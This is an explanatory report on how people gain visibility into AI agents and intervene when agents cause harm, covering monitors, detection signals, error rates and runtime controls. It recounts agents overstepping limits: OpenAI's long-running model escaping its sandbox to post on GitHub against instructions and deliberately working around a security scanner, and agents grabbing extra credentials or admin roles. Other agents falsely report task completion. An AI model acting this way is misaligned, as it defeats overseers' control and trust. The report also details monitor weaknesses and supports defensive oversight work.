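# Using Visibility to Intervene When AI Agents Cause or Threaten Harm

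## What is visibility into an AI agent, and what does it allow people to do?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending payments, with limited supervision. Most widely used agents are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents, 24 of which were released or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025.

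An AI agent may send a payment or delete a file before anyone has looked at what it is doing. To correct, restrict or stop it, people first need to know about its activity, and this knowledge is usually called visibility. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines it as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. The paper distinguishes visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. For example, a bank can block a suspicious payment without knowing why the model requested it.

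### An agent at work

A language model on its own produces only text. To take actions, it needs a harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to tools and accounts and carries out the actions it requests. Many researchers call this software scaffolding. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one pair of running shoes for less than $120. The model's first output might be a request to search a shop's website. The harness runs the search and feeds the results back to the model, whose next output names a product. The harness then puts that product in the basket and pays with the user's stored card.

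Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, give the example of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that can already compare products and buy goods through a web browser. They distinguish agents from older software in two ways. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent deals directly with the outside world. It can also work from vague instructions, as in the example, where the user doesn't say which shop to use, while a conventional program needs exact instructions.

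A company may run thousands of copies of the same shopping agent at once. Each copy is an agent instance, with its own user, history, memory and tools. If one instance orders ten items when the user wanted one, cancelling that order may be enough. If the error comes from the harness that all the copies share, the company has to consider every purchase any of them has made.

### Who can see what

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues distinguish the parties involved with an agent by what each contributes to it. The table applies the paper's definitions to the shoe purchase.

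| Party | Part in the purchase | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model, the harness or both | The design and the test results; the purchase itself only if it also runs the agent |
| Deployer | Runs the agent and offers it to the user | All the agent's inputs and outputs, unless it chooses not to collect them |
| User | Gives the instruction | The instruction, the result, and as many of the steps between as the product displays |
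| Compute provider | Supplies the hardware on which the agent runs | How much computing power its customer uses |
| Service provider | Operates an outside system, here the shop or the bank | Requests to its own service, often with no sign that an agent sent them |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI builds the model and harness for its ChatGPT Agent and runs the agent, so it can follow a task from instruction to result, except for what happens inside other companies' systems. The software company HubSpot has less visibility. Its business customers configure their own agents on its Breeze platform, which uses OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every way customers will use their agents, and that customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

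What users can see depends on the product. Of the 30 agents in the index, 10 show detailed traces of their actions and the model's visible reasoning, and another 6 show a summary of the reasoning without the detailed actions. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a usage limit. These counts come from public documents up to the end of 2025. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have features that their companies never documented.

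Of the parties in the table, the deployer sees the most, but some agents have no deployer because a user can download an open model and run it at home or on rented computers. Chan and colleagues suggest that in such cases compute providers could watch for very large deployments, and service providers could refuse agents that lack certain safeguards. A bank, for example, might accept only agents from deployers it trusts. They concede that an agent could get around such a rule by using the bank's ordinary website as a person would.

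### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues examine three measures that would give these parties more visibility into AI agents. They present the measures as options for further study and do not call for adopting them immediately.

Real-time monitoring means analysing an agent's activity as it happens. A deployer could have software check each action against rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out confidential data, and block any action that breaks them or alert a person. The checking has to be largely automatic because agents are too fast and too numerous for human reviewers. Monitoring can therefore prevent harm if the problem is immediately recognisable, as with a payment above a set amount. A recruiting agent that slowly skews a company's hiring is hard to catch this way because no single rejection looks wrong. A monitor that watches each agent separately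 will also miss harms that appear only across many agents, such as when a large number of them move money at the same moment and overload a market.

An agent identifier tells others that an agent, and possibly which agent, is taking part in an interaction. It prevents harm only if the recipient acts on it. For example, a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask for confirmation of a large order or turn the agent away. After a transaction, the identifier also helps investigators find the deployer and user behind it. Service providers often lack this information today. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and published stable technical details that websites can use to recognise an agent's traffic exist for only 7.

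Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and actions, and they are mainly useful after an incident. An investigator can use them to work out what an agent did, on whose instructions and with which tools. Logs also indirectly help prevent harm, because a deployer who finds a new kind of failure in old logs can write a monitoring rule against it. When harm builds up over months, as in the hiring example, reviewing the logs may reveal it early enough to prevent the rest. This requires the deployer to keep the logs for a long time, perhaps longer than the agent runs.

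Monitoring does not require storage. A filter can examine a message and block it without keeping a copy, and some cloud companies offer this arrangement to protect business customers' confidential data. But the deployer then loses most of its ability to reconstruct an incident later. This conflict between privacy and investigation grows as people use agents for more of their lives, because a full record of what someone's agents do amounts to a record of what that person does. Chan and colleagues therefore propose collecting more data on riskier activities and less on safer ones.

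### From seeing to intervening

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article that applies the economics and common law of agency to AI, describes three benefits of visibility. It helps people identify problems, can facilitate interventions that prevent or mitigate them, and helps people judge whether their methods of governing agents work. Kolt claims only that visibility can facilitate intervention, and also writes that monitoring "identifies problems" and "does not penalize or prevent them".

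Monitoring human agents can itself deter some misconduct. An employee who expects to be caught and fired for stealing has a reason not to steal. Kolt doubts that this carries over to AI agents, which do not by default value money, freedom or reputation. If the threat of a penalty does not restrain an agent, information about its behavior has to reach a person or program that can.

Chan and colleagues warn that people harmed by an agent may fully understand its activities and still be unable to intervene. The product may lack a suitable control. In the index, 20 of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, and 4 that run autonomously have none. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. Users may hesitate to use even a good control when other systems depend on the agent's work. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog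 post summarising the paper of the same name, Chan adds that people need effective processes for acting on information about agents, and that delay could be harmful.

The way from information to a changed outcome runs through five steps:

1. **Observe.** A person or a program receives data about what the agent is doing.
2. **Detect.** Someone, or an automatic check, recognises a problem in the data.
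3. **Decide.** A person with authority, or a rule that such a person set in advance, determines whether to intervene and how.
4. **Act.** The decision takes effect, for example when the harness blocks a request or the bank freezes a payment.
5. **Repair.** People undo the harm that has already occurred, or compensate for it.

An intervention prevents a particular effect only if the steps before repair finish in time. Counting from the moment of the agent's harmful action, and including in the detection time any wait for data, the condition is:

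**detection time + decision time + action time < time until the effect becomes irreversible**

Suppose the agent orders ten pairs of shoes instead of one, and the shop hands parcels to the courier two hours after an order. The user opens the confirmation email after 90 minutes, takes 10 minutes to work out what happened, and needs 5 more to cancel. The order is cancelled after 105 minutes, before the parcel leaves. If the user had not opened the email until the evening, the shoes would already have been on their way. The user could then only have repaired the mistake by sending nine pairs back, provided the shop was willing to take them.

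Under this condition, faster detection alone may achieve little. A monitor that flags a bad payment within a second cannot prevent it if the payment is final after a minute and the employee on duty takes an hour to answer. People can also meet the condition by keeping the effect reversible for longer. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer could pause a flagged activity until it has verified the user's approval, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. The pause gives people time to decide before the payment is final, but it also delays legitimate payments.

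Many harms accumulate, so there is no single deadline for intervening. If an agent sends a thousand wrong orders, the orders become irreversible at different times, and a late intervention can still undo those that remain reversible. The useful measure in such cases is how much harm each further minute of delay adds.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, suffered a failure of this kind in 2012. Its system was a conventional trading program that predated agents built on language models, but it too acted faster than its operators could respond. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, describes the failure step by step. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

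The program was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, and nobody had tested the old function since. When the market opened on 1 August, new orders triggered the old function. Without the count, the server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

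In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight's loss averaged about $10.2 million per minute over the 45 minutes, or $170,000 per second. No one can say how much it lost in any particular minute, because the total depended on the positions that had built up and the prices at which Knight could close them. As a rough estimate, stopping ten minutes sooner would have saved about $100 million.

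Knight had a warning well before those minutes began. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its internal systems sent automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old function. A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not review them. The firm therefore had the data it needed, and almost an hour and a half to detect the problem, decide what to do and act before it lost any money. The SEC judged that a procedure that fed the messages into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the whole event.

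At the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could halt orders. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them, and its figures lagged under heavy trading. The positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $148 million per minute. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. That is too fast for a person to decide to intervene but not for an automatic cut-off, which Knight already had for certain strategies of one of its trading groups.

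Knight also handled decision and action badly. It had no procedures to guide its staff in an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This exposed the old function on those servers too, and further customer orders triggered it. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis, but it would have interrupted a system that normally handled one percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and someone needed the authority to accept that interruption.

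The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, slightly more than Knight lost in an average minute. Knight owned the router, the account, the monitoring tool and the connection to the exchanges, so it could have taken every step needed to stop the orders on its own. In the shoe purchase, these powers are split between companies. The deployer can halt the agent but cannot recall the parcel, while the shop, which can hold the parcel, has never seen the user's instruction.

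## Which signals justify intervening, and how reliably are they caught?

At Knight Capital, the most obvious reason to intervene was an account far above its limit. AI agents rarely cross such a clear line. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) calls the evidence that justifies stopping a system "epistemic triggers". Its simplest example is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press because anyone can recognise the danger. An agent's actions are harder to interpret. Deleting a folder looks the same whether the agent is following the user's instruction or destroying the user's work.

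Perez points out that people can fail to press an escalator's stop button when someone is trapped, or press it for no reason and injure riders with the sudden stop. Monitors of AI agents make the same two kinds of error. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

### Six kinds of signal

The simplest signal is a forbidden action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an optional automatic check for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The check comes with more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or sending internal data outside the company. A single action is enough to trigger a rule, but someone has to anticipate that kind of action and write the rule first.

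A request for wider access can be a warning before any damage occurs. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another case, in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Neither agent had yet done any harm with the extra access. Many legitimate tasks also need new permissions, so a monitor has to compare the request with what the user wanted.

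The signal at Knight was an unusual rate or volume of activity. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists endless loops, extremely long outputs and excessive data retrieval as signs that someone is abusing an agent's resources. Counting requests doesn't require access to their content, so both service providers and deployers can do it. But normal volumes vary widely. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that computing use varied greatly between runs, even among successful ones. Their example is a data-analysis agent that needs 3 tool calls one day and 47 the next for an identical request. A limit of 20 calls would stop the second run even though nothing had gone wrong.

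People can also watch the agent's environment for harmful states, such as an account over its limit, a confidential file on a public website or a database with missing rows, whichever actions led to them. These signals can reveal damage that several agents caused together through individually harmless actions. But they often come late, because the harm has to exist before anyone can observe it. Some checks avoid this delay by examining the environment before an action. For example, Claude Code's check looks up whether a code repository is public or private before the agent uploads anything to it.

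Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor may notice a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. This signal appears to be getting less dependable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored compared with earlier models.

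Finally, a sequence of steps can be worrying when no single step is. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer database, reads customers' emails, saves what it finds to a working file and emails the team. Each step is reasonable for this task, but the email contains the raw customer data as well as the summary, so the agent has leaked personal information. A monitor that checks only the current action cannot connect the email with the data the agent read earlier.

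### Rules, statistical detectors and model monitors

Developers look for these signals in three main ways. A fixed rule checks an action or state against a condition set in advance. A statistical detector uses data from earlier runs to estimate how likely the current run is to go wrong. A model monitor is a language model that reads a description of the agent's activity and judges whether that activity is acceptable.

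| Type of monitor | What it needs to see | Typical delay per check | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The action, or one measurable fact about the environment | Under 0.01 milliseconds | Almost no computing; people must write and update the rules | Misses problems that nobody foresaw |
| Statistical detector | The current run and many earlier runs of similar tasks | Under 0.01 to about 30 milliseconds | Little computing; someone must collect and usually label the earlier runs | Less reliable on unfamiliar tasks |
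| Model monitor | The agent's actions and usually the user's instructions | About 0.6 seconds | One or more model calls per check | Error rates vary between models, and it can repeat the agent's mistakes |

The delay figures come from a few experiments and depend on the hardware and the model. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), for instance, reports 32 milliseconds for a statistical detector and 556 to 734 milliseconds for model monitors. Half a second is short compared with the time a person needs to check a payment, but the delays add up for an agent that takes thousands of small steps, and the deployer pays for every check.

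Fast monitors are not necessarily good at finding problems. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when something in the run looks wrong. The monitor makes no model calls and takes about 7 microseconds per run. In one test it reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer by about 23 percentage points, but withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced it by about 19.

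Model monitors can do equally badly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that falsely claim to have completed a task, and compares its best model monitor with a statistical detector that looks at the words in the record of a run. The 10% of runs that the detector ranked most suspicious contained 72% of all the false claims. The model's top 10% contained only 13%, and a random 10% would have contained about 10%. Even so, half of the runs that the detector flagged were false alarms.

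The detector had an advantage because it was trained on examples of the problem it was looking for. *TrajAD* (2026) similarly reports that general-purpose models struggled to recognise faulty sequences of steps, while a specially trained model did better. The choice of model also matters. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a comparison of many model monitors, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed fewer problems than some weaker models but raised more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* mostly excludes models that cost more than $10 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), because monitoring with them would be too expensive in practice.

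Several designs combine rules with review by a model, because each has drawbacks. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) argues that rules give reproducible results but cover only properties already defined, while running a model on every event becomes expensive as activity grows. Claude Code's automatic check uses rules to allow actions with little potential for damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project. A model examines the rest. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block the action, and reasons at length only if that first decision is to block.

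Anthropic shows this monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the results its tools return, to keep the agent from persuading the monitor that a dangerous action is fine. The monitor did worse on Anthropic's test of unauthorised actions when it also saw the explanations and results. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

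### SafetyDrift and the prediction of violations

Dhodapkar and Pishori designed a statistical detector for sequences like the customer email. After each step, it records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has read sensitive data is rated mild. If it also runs code, the rating rises to elevated, and if it irreversibly sends something over the network, the rating rises to violated.

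To estimate how agents move between these levels, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, usually about nine times each, for a total of 357 runs averaging about eight steps. They kept 72 runs for testing and used the other 285 to estimate the probabilities. In those 285 runs, an agent at the mild level stayed there on the next step 74% of the time, moved to elevated 13% and went directly to violated 13%.

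The detector treats the levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next level depends only on the current one. The risk over several steps then follows by multiplication. For an agent at the mild level, the probability of a violation within two steps is:

**0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24**

The first term covers an immediate violation, the second a violation after one more step at the mild level, and the third a violation after a step at the elevated level. At the elevated level, the probability of a violation on the next step is 7%. Over five steps, the risk rises to 46%. The detector uses separate probabilities for four types of task and intervenes when the risk exceeds a threshold.

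In the test, the detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. It also flagged 4 of the 34 harmless runs (11.8%), though with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 5% to 27%. A model monitor that looked at one action at a time caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the harmless runs. Showing it the three latest actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false-alarm rate to 47.1%.

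The comparison favours the detector, because the detector and the test share a definition of a violation that does not depend on what an email says. If an agent reads sensitive data, removes all personal details and emails a summary, the test still counts a violation, and a model monitor that correctly allowed the email is scored as having missed it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their violation rate may be too high for this reason.

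The type of task also explains most of SafetyDrift's result. Agents committed violations in all 100 runs of communication tasks and in 80 of the 100 runs that involved handling data, but in only 6 of the 157 runs of technical tasks. A simpler monitor could flag every communication and data-handling run at the start, without examining any steps. Over all 357 runs, it would have caught 96.8% of the violations and flagged 11.7% of the harmless runs, which is about as good as SafetyDrift. The researchers did not compare their detector with such a monitor, so it is unclear how much following the agent's steps improves detection. They also appear to have divided the data by run and not by task, in which case most of the test consisted of tasks that were also in the training data.

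Its reported speed of under 0.01 milliseconds per step also needs qualifying, because the rules can classify only 85% of steps and a language model has to classify the rest. If each of those takes as long as a check by the model monitor in the same study, the average is closer to 90 milliseconds, which is still fast enough to be useful. The experiment shows that a few facts about an agent's past steps can give a warning before a harmful step, at least in simulated tasks where violations are common.

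### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had to monitor sequences of actions in real use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on a difficult problem for hours or days. During limited internal use, staff observed unwanted behavior that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. The model often kept trying when it met a technical restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

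In one case, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, which stopped the model, but other participants had already seen the new method and used it to set further records.

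In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model deliberately worked around it. It stated this intention in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions was no longer sufficient, because each action could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

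OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

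OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

OpenAI's account supports the case for monitoring whole sequences, but it gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for this monitor. A replayed model does not always attempt the same action again, and the company had changed the model's training as well as its monitoring. The severity ratings are also open to question, since one of the supposedly minor misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which failed only because it timed out.

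### Why most alarms can be false

OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious, and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such interruptions are hard to avoid when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a deployer's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On an average day it produces:

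- real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

A monitor can therefore seem very accurate even though more than 99% of its alarms are false. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes 84 hours, and reviewers who see so many false alarms may stop paying attention. Catching all ten harmful actions instead of 9.5 would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%.

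A detector's test results may not carry over to everyday use if violations are rarer there. More than half of the test runs in *SafetyDrift* contained a violation, and 36 of the detector's 40 alarms were correct. If only one run in a hundred contained a violation and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 13 would be correct.

### Adding a second check

A deployer can send every alarm to a second, more careful monitor before anyone acts on it. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using. After the second check, only 0.4% remained blocked. But on a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions, the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, because it sometimes released an action that the first had rightly stopped.

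Put differently, the second check kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the real ones. Applied to the example, these proportions give the following daily averages:

| | Alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,010 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| Two checks | 58 | 8.5 | 15% | 1.5 |

People could examine 58 alarms in about five hours, but the deployer misses three times as many harmful actions. This tradeoff is good if the staff could not have reviewed a thousand alarms anyway, but bad if each missed action could destroy a company's data.

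The miss rates are uncertain. Anthropic's 17% is based on about nine missed actions. In a later Anthropic experiment, the check blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests for human approval, but notes that the other 11% would still have gone through.

Two checks also help less if they make the same mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues raise this problem for AI agents used as monitors, which can share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions, and an action is blocked if either monitor flags it. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss 0.25%. If both miss the same actions, they still miss 5% together, and the second monitor adds only running costs and false alarms.

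An agent and its monitor can make the same mistake. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the monitor had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, both the agent and the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A rule that always requires confirmation before overwriting history would not depend on how either of them interpreted the request. However, Rabanser and colleagues note that rules cover few new kinds of failure, and suggest designing systems so that the monitor fails for different reasons than the agent.

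### Choosing a threshold and a first response

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to justify an intervention. A low threshold catches more harm and interrupts more harmless work. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this choice a policy decision, and suggest that a medical agent should have a lower threshold than a coding assistant. One way to make the decision is to compare the expected benefit of intervening with the expected cost:

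**p × H > (1 − p) × C**

Here p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the average harm prevented by intervening on a real alarm, and C is the harm done by a needless intervention. In the example with one check, p is about 0.9%, so intervening on every alarm is worthwhile only if H is more than 105 times C. If the intervention ends the agent's session and a needless one wastes an hour of work, H must exceed 105 hours of lost work. If the monitor refuses only that action and the agent loses ten seconds finding another way, an H of 18 minutes of lost work is enough. A deployer can therefore respond mildly to alarms that would not justify ending the session.

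When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. Repeated refusals are stronger evidence than one refusal, but how much stronger depends on whether false alarms are independent. If they were independent and affected 0.1% of actions, three in a row would occur by chance once in a billion attempts. But an agent with a legitimate task may try three versions of the same harmless action and trigger the same false alarm each time.

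Rabanser and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds for intervening to the importance of the task, the reversibility of the action and the risk accumulated during a session. They present this as a research direction and have not tested it. For a shopping agent, it could mean a high threshold when the agent puts a product in the basket and a low one when it makes a payment that the bank cannot recall.

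Any such threshold depends on a realistic estimate of p, and a model's stated confidence may not provide one. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that blocks code changes whenever its reviewing agent is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. The team later discovers that the agent is right only 55% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, and that the rule has blocked dozens of good changes. In their experiments, recent models stated more realistic confidence levels than older ones. But on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, recent models were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. A deployer can get a better estimate by recording which of its past alarms were real.

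If a warning concerns a pattern that has developed over several days, the deployer may have no single action left to refuse and would instead have to restrict what the agent can do next.

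## What can be done short of switching an agent off?

A deployer can intervene in many ways without shutting an agent down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It recommends matching the response to the severity of the problem, from slowing or pausing the agent to ending it. Some interventions are milder still, such as asking the user what an unclear instruction meant.

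The table lists eight interventions, roughly from the least to the most restrictive.

| Intervention | What monitoring has to reveal | Useful work it saves | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | An instruction with more than one plausible meaning | Everything so far | Any process the agent has already started |
| Correct an instruction | What the agent has misunderstood | Everything except steps based on the mistake | The agent, with all its permissions |
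| Reject one action | The action, before it runs | The rest of the task | The agent, which may try another way |
| Require approval | Which types of action are risky | The whole task, with delays | Every action that needs no approval |
| Narrow permissions | Which tools or data the problem involves | Work that the remaining permissions allow | The agent, with fewer permissions |
| Slow the agent | An unusual rate of activity | Most of the task, finished later | The same activity at a lower rate |
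| Pause the agent | Signs that something is wrong | The agent's history and partial results | Other instances, and processes outside the harness |
| End the session | Signs of a serious problem | Results already saved | Other instances, scheduled jobs and stored memory |

The mildest interventions tend to need the most information. Someone can pause an agent on suspicion alone, but they have to know what the agent misunderstood to correct an instruction. A deployer with poor monitoring may therefore have to stop agents that a better-informed deployer could have corrected.

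A correction has to reach the agent before its next decision. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a harness that adds the correction to the result of the agent's latest tool call, which the agent reads before choosing its next step. The harness compares the agent's actions with what the user wants and allows less deviation for destructive actions than for information gathering. It also spaces out its corrections and avoids repeating them.

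Rejecting an action stops it before it runs, so there is nothing to undo. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, a monitor labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If an action is rejected, the agent receives the reason, as with Claude Code's check, and proposes another action from the same state. But the agent keeps all its tools and may achieve the same effect in another way, as OpenAI's long-running model did when a scanner blocked it.

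Narrower permissions close some of these routes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, describes separate permissions for each tool, spending caps and human approval for irreversible actions. It notes that human approval raises costs and makes agents less responsive, and that strict rules can block unusual but harmless actions. One remedy it suggests is to tighten the rules only when the situation is uncertain or an attack seems likely.

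Slowing an agent is useful when nobody knows yet whether anything is wrong. If an agent sends 600 emails an hour and a person needs ten minutes to check a suspicion, the agent will send another 100 emails during the check. A limit of 30 emails an hour would reduce that to five.

Even ending a session may leave the cause of the problem in place. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and a mistaken note can lead to the same error in a later session. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of immediate blocking cannot distinguish "a stopped event from a repaired cause".

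### Oversight layers

All of these interventions require controls that work while the agent is running. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) makes it a design requirement that a system that observes failures can also change the agent's inputs, sequence of steps or stored state during the run.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight layer" for a system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and provides an interface for intervening. The user, a manager who reviews several employees' agents, or a trusted automatic system can then give the agent missing information or reject its action.

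In the shoe purchase, the detector might flag ten pairs in the basket when the user asked for one. The interface could then show the order beside the user's instruction, with buttons to change the quantity or refuse the payment. With the detector alone, the user would get a warning and have to find the shop's cancellation page.

Chan and colleagues also expect oversight layers to make agents more useful. If an agent is stuck in a loop, a person can help it without restarting the task. Records of what users approved can help settle who is responsible for a harmful action. Records of rejections show which agents are unreliable, and this could help insurers set their terms. Unlike agent identifiers, an oversight layer can benefit a deployer even if few other deployers have one.

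Chan and colleagues suggest that an AI company could hesitate to let users limit activities that earn it money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements. They also warn that people may ignore alarms they find too complicated, or trust an automatic system without checking it.

### Six ways to interrupt a running agent

A conventional access system can only allow or deny a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a wider range of responses for agents that work inside a company. A central policy engine evaluates the agent's plan, its permissions and what it has already done in the session. The company's existing controls over networks, identities, devices and data then carry out the engine's decision.

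The engine has six operations. Each takes the agent's current state as an input, together with the inputs in the table.

| Operation | Further inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A condition to wait for and, optionally, a time limit | A suspended agent that resumes from the same point when the condition holds or the time runs out |
| Escalate | Information about the case, and a person or system with more authority | A suspended agent that waits for an answer |
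| Narrow | The permissions to remove | An agent that continues with fewer permissions |
| Modify | The proposed action and a rule for rewriting it | An agent that continues with the rewritten action |
| Defer | A condition and a deadline | An action that proceeds once the condition holds, or a new decision at the deadline |
| Rollback | An earlier saved state and a list of the actions taken since | The earlier state, after the system has reversed whatever it can |

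Tallam defines pausing and deferring so that, when time runs out, a paused agent resumes but a deferred action goes back to the engine for a new decision. A deployer who suspects serious harm should therefore not put a time limit on a pause, because the agent would continue even if nobody had examined the alarm.

One operation can lead to another. In Tallam's examples, a pause may end with a modified action, a deferral that reaches its deadline may end in a rollback, and a person who receives an escalation may narrow the agent's permissions. Suppose a customer-support agent tries to refund $900 when refunds above $500 need approval. The engine escalates the request to a manager, who might stop the agent from paying out money but let it keep looking up accounts and answering questions.

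Tallam would attach the approval rule to the power to pay out money, not to the refund tool. Otherwise the agent could give the customer several small credits totaling $900 without triggering the rule.

An agent that doesn't know its action was modified could tell its user that it did something it did not do. This could happen in Tallam's design, where the agent continues as if the rewritten action had been its own. Rejecting an action does not have this drawback. In *OSGuard*, for example, the agent learns why the monitor rejected its proposal.

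The engine can interrupt at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the record is sealed afterwards. The critical point comes just before an action takes effect outside the agent's own system. Until then, the engine can block the action, but afterwards it has to reverse the effects, which is impossible for a sent email. Tallam considers planning the most valuable point to intervene, but few existing harnesses let other software intervene there.

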